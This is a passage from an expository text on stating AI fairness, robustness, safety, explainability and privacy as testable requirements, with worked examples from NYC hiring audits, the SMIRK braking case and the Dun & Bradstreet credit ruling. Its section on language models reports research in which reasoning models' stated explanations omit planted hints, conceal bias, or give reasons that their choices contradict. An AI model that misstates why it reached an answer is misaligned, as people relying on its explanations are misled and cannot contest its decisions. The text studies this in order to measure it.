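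In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because the most selected group always has a ratio of 1. Auditors evidently disagreed about which group to use for comparison, even though the rule gives a formula. The rule also lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants. One audit used scores from a random-number generator, so its results provide no information about the tool.

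The biggest problem is missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and the law forbids guessing it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much each ratio could change if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. In the city's example, 250 applicants are of unknown race or sex. If all were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the ratio for Black applicants would be 0.51 instead of 0.84. If the tool had selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

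Across the real audits, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. Under the assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%. Even 28% is too high for a published ratio above 0.8 to be reassuring.

Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit by the New York State Comptroller, who examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

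The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that its enforcement in general will become more aggressive. But better enforcement would only make disclosures more accurate, because employers would still have no limit to meet.

The federal basis of the measure is also disappearing. The city's rule takes its racial and ethnic groups from the form companies use to report their workforce's make-up to the EEOC. Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026) reports that the agency voted on 8 December to abolish this reporting requirement. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the agency has also approved a final rule withdrawing the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC had said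 that the withdrawal would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. New York can keep its formula but may have to write its own list of groups.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 still protects applicants from screening tools that create unfair barriers. Burrows says the test for any such tool is whether it measures what the job requires. An impact ratio does not measure this, so an employer would need a second requirement, for example that the tool's scores predict later job performance equally well for men and women. That would bring back both the conflict between measures and the doubts about labels.

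### When a language model does the screening

The city's calculation works as well for a language model that rates CVs from 1 to 10 as for any other tool. It is harder to apply to a model that writes a paragraph about each applicant for a recruiter to read, because there is no score or selection from which to calculate a rate. The employer may also conclude that the law doesn't cover such a model. Consumer Reports' *New Research* criticises the law for letting companies decide whether their software "substantially assists" a decision.

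An employer could still write a checkable requirement for such a model. A tester could give it pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the name is typically male or female. Recruiters who cannot see the names would then read the model's paragraph on each CV and decide whether to interview the person. The requirement would limit how often the two verdicts in a pair differ. The tester should also submit some CVs twice unchanged, because a language model's responses can vary and recruiters can be inconsistent. If verdicts differ in 6% of the unchanged pairs and 7% of the pairs with different names, the name probably has little effect.

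This test covers less than the impact ratio does. If the model marks people down for employment gaps, and more women than men have them, every pair of CVs could get matching verdicts even though the model puts women at a disadvantage. To notice this, the employer would have to compare the interview rates of real male and female applicants.

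## Robustness and safety as checkable requirements: detecting pedestrians

An emergency braking system for cars is harder to test than a risk score, which a county can test with two columns of records. Someone first has to specify what the braking system should brake for. In a typical design, a radar measures an object's distance and how fast the car is approaching it, and a learned detector classifies whether the object in the camera image is a pedestrian.

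Rahimi (2019), in *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, gives "pedestrian" as an example of a concept that is hard to specify. The dictionary definition quoted in *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), "a person going on foot", leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" would include them, but also everyone sitting in the other cars. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that listing body parts doesn't solve the problem, because "leg", "torso" and "arm" are just as hard to specify.

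An incomplete description can still be useful. For example, if a pedestrian must be under 9 feet tall (*An Analysis of ISO 26262*, 2017), the system can discard anything taller. Rahimi proposes building a widely accepted benchmark for such concepts to find gaps in the data and the model. The white paper goes further and treats the data set as part of the specification. On this view, a team whose pictures show no wheelchair users has specified, even if unintentionally, a car that need not stop for them.

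### Small changes to an image

Much research on robustness avoids defining a pedestrian and asks only that the detector's answer stay the same when the image changes slightly. A detector *f* is robust around an image *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

The distance ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is often the largest change in any single pixel value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 means that making pixels up to 8 steps lighter or darker cannot change the answer.

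This is far more precise than "any circumstances", the phrase in ISO/IEC 25059, but a team can't prove it by testing images. A colour picture of 752 by 480 pixels contains about 1.08 million values. If each can take 17 settings, the number of pictures to test has about 1.3 million digits. The team needs formal analysis instead. The 2023 part of ISO/IEC 24029, the series on neural-network robustness, explains how to select and apply methods for it. The team still has to choose the property to prove and the region of images over which to prove it.

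A region defined by ε suits faint sensor noise or subtle tampering, but not most of the changes that happen on a road. When a cloud covers the sun, every pixel may darken by 40 steps, which a driver would hardly notice. Raindrops change some pixels a lot, and blur changes the edges of everything in view. A picture of a different street is not close to any picture the team checked, so the proof doesn't cover it.

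If ε were raised to 40, a detector could have to give the same answer with and without a pedestrian to meet the requirement. At dusk, a pedestrian in a dark coat may differ from the road behind by fewer than 40 steps, so the region would include a picture of the same road with nobody on it. The definition also doesn't require the answer to be right, so a detector that always reports "no pedestrian" is robust for every ε.

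### People as the yardstick

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* that nobody had systematically defined which changes count as small. They proposed that a detector should tolerate whatever changes people tolerate. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) developed this proposal into requirements that a computer can check.

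They measure a change by how much it degrades the picture for a human viewer, using an existing measure called visual information fidelity (VIF). VIF is 1 for a picture as good as the original and falls towards 0 as visible information disappears. The size of the change is 1 − VIF, or 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the picture. Hu and colleagues then define two properties:

- Correctness-preservation: for changes up to a limit *t*c, the model's accuracy on the changed images is at least as high as on the originals.
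- Prediction-preservation: for changes up to a limit *t*p, the model gives the same answer as on the original at least as often as it does for the slightest changes. Nobody has to label the images to check this.

In one illustration, a model gets one of three pictures right, and two of six copies with altered brightness. Its accuracy is still one third, so it preserves correctness despite being wrong most of the time. But it does not preserve its predictions, because its answer for one of the six copies differs from its answer for the original.

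To find the limits, Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each picture contained a car. They tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, brightness and noise, with 1,000 pairs of original and changed pictures for each. Five people judged each picture, which gave 80,000 answers, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The limit is the point where human performance drops by a statistically significant amount. For frost, the limit was 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for predictions. In a second set of pictures with much lower resolution, both limits were 0.61, so a team can't reuse limits from one kind of image for another.

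Hu and colleagues then tested 13 image-recognition models, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Accuracy fell by about 0.1 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of change. The models also ranked differently than on existing robustness benchmarks, whose images cover either more or less than the range of changes people can cope with.

The result sounds worse than it is, because the requirement allows no loss of accuracy. To pass, a model must have a measured loss so far below zero that chance can't explain it. A model that truly lost nothing would pass only about one test in 20. ResNet50, a widely used model, lost 0.45 points when Hu and colleagues added noise, with a standard error of 0.61. The upper limit on its loss is 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 ≈ 1.45 points. It would pass if the requirement allowed a loss of 2 points, as the bank's fairness requirement allows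 a gap of 3.

Oddly, the requirement also becomes stricter when fewer people take part in the experiment. A drop in human performance is then harder to detect, so the tolerated range comes out wider and the machine has to perform well across all of it.

For emergency braking, a team would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians and add rain and darkness, which were not among the eight changes. It would also have to decide whether human performance is the right standard. Drivers often fail to see pedestrians at night, so a requirement based on human sight would allow the system to miss them too. Matching human sight is a sensible minimum, but a buyer may reasonably want more from a system meant to help when the driver has failed.

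### From a hazard to a detection rate

Neither kind of robustness indicates how good the detector has to be for the car to be safe. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, starts from the car's safety. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of an argument. Together these form a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

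Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case of this kind for the learned component of SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They adapted many of the requirements from a study of pedestrian crossings by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. The reasoning runs from the hazard to the detector:

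1. The system can cause harm by missing a pedestrian or by braking for nothing ("ghost braking"). A driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian, but has no chance to counteract ghost braking.
2. The car must therefore brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. The detector must therefore recognise pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and must reject objects unlike those in its training data.
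4. Numerical limits on errors make this testable.

All of this applies only in stated operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. SMIRK's conditions are very easy: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, clean sensors, no other traffic, a speed of at most 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. One robustness requirement is that the detector perform as required "in all situations" within these conditions, which exclude rain and night. SMIRK can therefore meet this requirement without any data from either.

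The conditions determine what data is needed. Borg and colleagues required pictures that were relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, the pictures had to include pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, and the box marking each pedestrian could be at most 10% larger than necessary. The simulator offered eight human figures, which effectively define a pedestrian in SMIRK. The team put each figure through 616 scenarios. All the children were boys, all the road workers were men, and none of the figures used a wheelchair.

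Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on three figures that were new to it: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. They also tested it with a "safety cage", whose main part is a second network that reconstructs each detected object. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unfamiliar, and the system then doesn't brake for it.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
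|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone fails the requirement on false detections. Adding the cage fixes this, but the system then misses about 18 times as many nearby pedestrians. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how the danger of ghost braking compares with the danger of hitting someone. The limits of 7% for missed pedestrians and 0.1% for false detections imply a balance between these dangers, but they weren't derived from an acceptable number of injuries. The required detection rate of 93%, for instance, comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, which Borg and colleagues then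 found workable for SMIRK.

They conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but their figures don't quite support this. The specification requires 99% of five-image runs to contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may contain more, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. With the cage, 2.3% of runs contain more than one miss, which is within the report's limit but above the specification's.

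The average for missed pedestrians doesn't show how much more often the system missed the construction worker. The cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of him. Each pedestrian figure appears in roughly 30,700 of the pictures taken at that range, so the system missed him in about 8% of them, above the 7% limit. The cage apparently rejected many pictures of him because he looked unlike the three people in the training data. Road workers are among the people most likely to be standing on a road, so a limit for each type of pedestrian would have been more useful than a single limit for all.

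Even a percentage of correct detections depends on which images are counted. Borg and colleagues divided the number of correct detections by the number of all images within 80 metres, including nearly 6,000 without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored only about 96%. Another tester might leave those images out and get more than 99% for the same detector.

Finally, the team tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, and repeated each with small random variations. The system braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. This is weak evidence about ghost braking on real roads, where there are dogs, statues and life-size advertisements. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator contains only what they put in it.

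### How many trials without a failure?

A run of tests without a failure supports a limit on the failure rate, and the calculation is short. If a system fails in a share *p* of independent trials, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

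SMIRK's 26 tests with shapes, counting the variations, therefore rule out only a ghost-braking rate above about 11%. Its 50 tests with pedestrians rule out only a rate of failing to brake above about 6%. Both limits assume that the tests are a random sample of what the car will meet, but the team chose them to cover combinations of distance, speed and direction.

SMIRK's final test used 208,884 images, but they came from 1,888 scenarios recorded at ten frames per second. If the detector misses a construction worker in one frame, it will probably miss him in the next, so the number of images overstates the number of independent trials.

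A better unit is the crossing, meaning one pedestrian who steps in front of the car once. At 70 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet road needs

19.4 × 0.5 + 19.4² / (2 × 5) ≈ 47 metres

to stop. A manufacturer could write:

*On rural roads at up to 70 km/h, the system shall recognise a pedestrian who is in the car's path before the car comes within 50 metres, in at least 99% of crossings. The supplier shall show this with 95% confidence, separately for adults, children, wheelchair users and road workers, and for dry daylight, rain and dusk.*

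This gives 12 combinations, and 300 crossings without a miss would be enough for each. But a good detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 would complete all 3,600 crossings without a miss only about 3% of the time. A fairer test uses about 775 crossings per combination and allows up to three misses in each. It gives the same confidence, and the good detector would pass all 12 tests about 90% of the time. A second requirement has to limit ghost braking, since a car that brakes constantly would pass these tests.

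Testing alone is impractical for the rarest failures. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from a requirement that a car on a motorway leave its safe area less than once in 100 million hours. By the 3/*p* rule, showing through testing that a car meets this requirement would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars would still need 34 years, and the count would start again whenever the manufacturer changed the model.

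*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) surveys research, standards and regulation, and concludes that nobody can yet expect formal proofs of safety for systems as complex as those in automated cars. Manufacturers therefore have to combine tests of the parts with an argument about how failures spread from one part to another.

### Revisions to the method

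Shahbeigi and colleagues attempt such an argument for a system that keeps a car in its lane. They translate the limit for the car into one for its perception system, which may not misjudge the car's position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. From this they derive that the learned model must be at least 88.9% accurate, find more than 91% of lane markings, and be right in more than 99.5% of its detections.

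Whether a model with 88.9% accuracy can support a limit of one failure in 100 million hours depends on how errors persist from frame to frame. If errors in successive frames were independent, a model that is wrong in 11.1% of frames would be wrong 143 times in a row with a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁶. If a badly worn marking misleads the model in every frame, the probability is the chance of meeting such a marking. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume something in between, which gives a required accuracy of 97.3%. They then relax this to 88.9% because other parts of the car compensate for some errors. The result is traceable, so a critic can see which step to challenge, and the relaxation to 88.9% is the weakest.

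Shahbeigi and colleagues also revise how AMLAS treats robustness. The 2021 guidance sets performance and robustness requirements separately, which is why SMIRK has numbers for performance but phrases such as "irrespective of their size" for robustness. The revised approach applies the performance limits in one set of conditions, such as sunshine, then adds rain and other variations until it covers the whole operational design domain, so robustness has the same measures and thresholds as performance.

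Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, the journal version of AMLAS, set similar requirements for detecting stop signs. The detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a non-existent one in less than 1%, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Paterson and colleagues combine these into a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90 across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage to the sign. A team would have to test a selection of the 1,728 possible combinations. The single score is a step backwards, since the 2021 guidance warns against relying on one measure, and a model could make up for missed signs with very accurate positions.

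In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's own specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor, and on ISO 21448, which covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a detector trained without images of wheelchairs. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on deriving the learned component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, managing data sets, building the safety argument, and monitoring the system after release. A month earlier, Ullrich and colleagues had criticised automotive standards for lagging behind general AI standards on data and the whole system life cycle, both of which the new specification covers. It doesn't supply a number like SMIRK's 7%, so manufacturers still have to justify their own.

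### Robust detectors and safe cars

In two of SMIRK's 25 pedestrian scenarios, the car hit the pedestrian although the detector had recognised the person in the first possible frame. In one, the person started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. No improvement to the detector would have prevented this, but a lower speed might have, as might a system that detected the person before the radar predicted a collision. The test report counts both scenarios as passes because the requirement was only to brake.

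A car can also be safe with a detector that isn't robust. Suppose the detector fails in fog, but the car reliably recognises fog and then goes no faster than walking pace. The detector would fail any robustness test that includes fog, but pedestrians would still be safe. Hawkins and colleagues allow a less demanding requirement for the learned component if another part of the system provides a backup. The backup then needs its own test, because the car's safety depends on it.

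Some of the detector's errors are harmless. SMIRK's testers counted a detection as false if the box overlapped too little with the pedestrian's true outline. With the cage on, the false detections within 80 metres were of this kind, mostly of distant children, and braking for them would have been right. Errors can also differ greatly in their consequences. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters far less than reading it as 70, though both count as one error.

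A manufacturer therefore needs requirements at both levels. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recommended specifying the whole system precisely, because a property such as keeping a minimum distance from obstacles can be stated without defining what the learned part should recognise. York has since published SACE, separate guidance for whole systems that sits above AMLAS, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. For emergency braking, a requirement on the car could limit the speed at which it hits anyone who steps out more than 20 metres ahead. A tester could check that with a dummy and a speed sensor, without inspecting the software.

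## Explainability as a checkable requirement: a refused phone contract

An explanation has to match what the software did, and a particular reader has to understand it. A tester therefore needs access to both the software and readers. Practitioners ranked explainability near the bottom of the qualities worth testing, but the law requires it for automated credit checks in the EU.

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by a credit bureau, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The bureau told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that anything further was a trade secret. The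 information it sent also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

An Austrian court decided in 2019 that the bureau had told CK too little. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, thought the bureau had already done enough. CK sued again, and the second court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the bureau owed her. The Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22).

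### What the Court required

The bureau has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and it must let her understand which of her data the bureau used. The Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that she must be able to understand how the bureau used that data. The GDPR gives people the right to contest automated decisions, and CK can't contest hers without knowing the reasons for it.

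The Court ruled out answering with a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or with a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. The bureau might write, for example, that CK would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months.

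An expert appointed by the second Austrian court had wanted much more disclosed, including the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the scores the same formula produced in the six months before and after hers. With these, CK or someone she hired could have recalculated her score. A sentence about her address is easier to read, but she cannot check it.

If the bureau claims that the information CK wants is a trade secret, it must still give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much CK may see. The authority or court can then also compare the bureau's explanation with the formula. The Court held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like the one in an Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

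Austrian institutions have since clarified some details. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the data protection authority, told the industry within two weeks that a general description would probably not be enough and that the answer must deal with the individual case. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), the supreme administrative court, limited who can demand an explanation. It overturned a ruling in favour of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up, because the lower court had not established that the score led to any decision affecting him. On the same day, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, the court decided that the macroeconomic statistics behind a score are not in themselves personal data.

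### Explainable to whom, and about what?

The formula that the Court considered useless to CK might be what an engineer needs. Requirements researchers include the audience in their definitions of explainability. Köhl and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a system is explainable only to someone, about something and in a context. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) likewise concludes that explainability "is not an absolute requirement but relative".

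Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers, discussed them with philosophers and psychologists, and added an explainer to the definition. They call a system explainable if someone or something can give the addressee information that lets them understand the aspect in question. They point out that this definition makes explainability measurable, because researchers already test understanding with questionnaires and usability tests.

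They also compiled a catalogue of 57 qualities that explainability can affect. Most of them benefit. Seven only suffer, including trade secrets, development cost and the ability to respond in real time. Others can go either way:

- Explanations can help people make more accurate decisions, but can also persuade them to accept a wrong suggestion.
- They can reveal that a model relies on sensitive data, which the developers can then remove, but they can also disclose such data.
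- They can help people understand how a system protects itself, but can also help an attacker to game it.

If a credit bureau tells customers how much a recent move counts against them, some may stop reporting their moves. Neither the catalogue nor Indykov and colleagues' table of tactics gives the size of these effects, so the bureau has to measure them itself.

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) puts the definition into a template, in which a system must be explainable for a target group, in a context, with respect to the thing to be explained. For CK, the group is customers without technical training, the context is a letter that they read at home, and the thing to be explained is one refusal. With measures and limits added, the requirement could read:

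*When an operator refuses a customer because of the bureau's score, the bureau shall, on request, send the customer a letter that explains the refusal.*

- *Content: every letter shall list the personal data that affected the score, state whether each item raised or lowered it, and give one change in the data that would have led to a contract.*
- *Fidelity: when a tester makes that change and leaves all other data as they were, the score shall reach the operator's minimum in at least 99% of cases.*
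- *Understanding: after reading the letter, at least 80% of customers shall be able to pick, from four altered versions of their own data, the only one that would have passed. The letter's own example shall not be among them.*

*The bureau shall show the last two with 95% confidence.*

Checking about 300 randomly chosen letters and finding no failures would satisfy the fidelity clause. To satisfy the understanding clause, at least 170 of 200 randomly chosen customers would have to answer correctly. Each of the three clauses covers something the other two miss.

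### Complete, faithful or understood

The content clause is the easiest to check because a clerk can do it with a list. But a letter can contain everything on the list and still be false or useless. The bureau's original answer included a type of data and its weighting but did not fit the result. A letter could also state that CK would have passed if she had been ten years older, which may be true but gives her nothing to act on.

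A system can return an explanation that doesn't reflect how its model reached the answer. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in saliency maps, the kind of heat map that the flower app returns with its answers. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, which destroyed what the networks had learned, but the maps from some popular methods hardly changed. Those maps had looked convincing partly because they traced the edges of objects, which an edge detector can do without any classifier. A tester could run the same check on the bureau by scrambling its credit model. If the letters still gave the same reasons, those reasons could not have come from the model.

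Fidelity is hard to define. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several measures, two of which are simple enough to apply to CK's case. Suppose the model puts her risk of not paying at 90% because of an unpaid bill and a recent move, and either fact alone would produce the same figure. The letter mentions only the bill.

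- *Sufficiency* keeps the facts in the letter and deletes the rest. The risk stays at 90%, so the letter gets a perfect result.
- *Comprehensiveness* deletes the facts in the letter and keeps the rest. The risk again stays at 90%, so the letter gets no credit at all.

If CK proved that she had paid the bill, the operator would still refuse her. Comprehensiveness is therefore closer to what she needs, and closer to the Court's suggestion about changes in the data. Shanklin and colleagues show that these two measures and a third can each rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They argue that the purpose and setting of an explanation must justify the choice of measure. US lenders, for example, must tell applicants they refuse the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposed method for selecting those reasons and found that the legal setting justified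 some of the bank's choices and left others open. The requirement "the explanation shall be faithful" is therefore no easier to check than "the system shall be fair".

Many lenders explain decisions with methods such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input pushed a prediction up or down, instead of testing explanations against the model directly. Some now have a language model turn the estimates into prose. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. They gave a small language model the four most important factors and told it to stick to them. In one case they audited, the text reversed the direction of three of the four. One case can't show how often this happens, and a larger model would probably do better. But the estimates were shaky too. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most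 important factors, though they agreed on the order so weakly that it could be chance.

An explanation can match the estimates perfectly and still add claims they don't cover. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives a sample letter for a refused loan that scores 100% on the factors' values, directions and ranking, and states the right probability. The letter also advises the applicant to ask for a much shorter loan, "ideally closer to 18 months". Those scores don't measure whether the model would have approved an 18-month loan. Testing the fidelity clause for CK would check this, because the tester has to run the model with the changed data.

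Tests of understanding can fail in the opposite way. Someone who memorised Pratama and Tseng's faulty text could get full marks in a quiz about it and still be wrong about three of the four factors. The clause for CK therefore has customers predict what the system would do.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used the same idea to test 18 language models. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. Mayne and colleagues divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

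(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors answered wrongly after reading the explanation. A bureau whose letters performed this way could show a clear average benefit while badly misleading perhaps one customer in ten.

The formula also shows a gap in the clause for CK. If 75% of customers could pick the right version without a letter and 80% could with one, the letters would remove only (0.80 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 20% of the errors. The bureau should therefore test a second group of customers who haven't seen their letters and set a minimum for the gain. It can't use the figures from Mayne and colleagues because their readers were all language models.

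### When a language model gives its own reasons

An operator might let a language model both make the decision and explain it. The explanation would then come from the system under test, and testers would have no table of factors to compare it with. Researchers often test such explanations by planting a hint in the question, for instance that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

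Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers, described the hint's influence in 59% of such cases. A DeepSeek model without this training did so in 7%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models with six kinds of hint and found rates from about 40% to 90%. In a simpler keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87% of their working notes but only 29% of their final answers. This difference matters to someone like CK, who would receive the answer but probably never see the notes.

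These percentages depend heavily on what the tester counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that invite the model to agree with the user, kappa between two of the methods was as low as 0.06, barely better than chance. If a contract required a model to "acknowledge what influenced it" in 80% of cases, two honest testers could easily reach opposite verdicts.

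Failing to mention a hint may not even be a fault. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and points out that a model may mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning, for example while checking its answer at the end. An omission is still serious if the law forbids using the omitted factor. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, found cases in which models' explanations concealed the influence of social bias.

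Mayne and colleagues found a similar case without planting anything. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its stated reason was the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. The researchers still draw a fairly positive conclusion, because models' accounts of their own answers helped the predictors more than accounts by other models, even stronger ones. The models tested are no longer the strongest available, so an operator would have to repeat the test on its own model.

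*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a refused contract. Small open models had to pick the right answer to a question from several candidates, each with a short profile, and say what was missing from a rejected candidate. In a pilot, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact in about 32% of the specific rejections. A refusal letter with this fault would satisfy the content clause, because it gives a reason.

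Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it and asked again. In one run, this moved the model's choice to the rejected candidate more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. The effect was not statistically significant with three other models, or with six candidates instead of four. The clearest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the candidate the model had named than to one it had not mentioned. If a customer sent in a missing payslip and then got the contract, that would therefore be only weak evidence that the payslip was the reason, and the operator would also need to test an irrelevant document.

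### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 against using a black box for high-stakes decisions and explaining it afterwards when a readable model, such as a short list of rules or a table of points, would do. A simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always agreed with the black box would amount to the black box itself. Rudin also denies that readable models are necessarily less accurate.

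The usual reply is that complex models predict better. According to Pratama and Tseng, their advantage over readable models in credit scoring is large enough that lenders don't want to give it up. But their own results show that a statistical improvement can be small in practice. Their elaborate system caught only six more of 1,422 defaults than a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and cut costs by less than 2%. Random forests are also hard to read, so this comparison doesn't settle the dispute. It does suggest that a lender should count the extra defaults a readable model would miss before deciding that it needs a black box.

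Rudin's point about simpler explanations is also weaker for a single refusal. The sentence "you would have passed with two years at your address" can be exactly true of a black box because it doesn't describe the whole model, and the bureau can check it by running the model once more.

Germany has begun trying the readable alternative on a large scale. In March 2026 the credit bureau SCHUFA, which holds data on about 68 million people, introduced a score from 100 to 999 points based on twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score, and Fiedler (2026) reports in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that people can calculate it themselves. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?*, about a quarter of the companies that used its older industry scores have switched, and the new score will also replace the one for telecommunications.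 A German in CK's position may therefore soon be able to add up the points behind a refusal.

The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) collected complaints about the new SCHUFA score from March to May 2026 for *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). Some customers could not tell which factors had lowered their rating, and said that SCHUFA answered specific questions with general information. One had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but scored only 695. The federation selected striking cases and warns that they don't show how common such problems are.

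The complaints are of two kinds, and only one concerns explainability. If a customer can't see why a rating fell, the explanation has failed, however simple the table of points is. The bureau would need the understanding test to find out how many others are in the same position. Another customer asked what a home has to do with a person's finances. That customer evidently understood that the address counted and objected to the rule itself. The Court wanted explanations to make this kind of challenge possible.

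## Privacy as a checkable requirement: a language model trained with a formal guarantee

A privacy requirement limits what others can learn about a customer's data. The Gothenburg catalogue defines privacy to mean that an observer cannot tell whether a specific individual's information went into a result. This definition resembles differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee, but is too strict if taken literally. If no single record could make any difference to a model, no collection of records could either, and the model would learn nothing. Differential privacy instead sets a numerical limit on how much difference one record can make.

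### What the guarantee means

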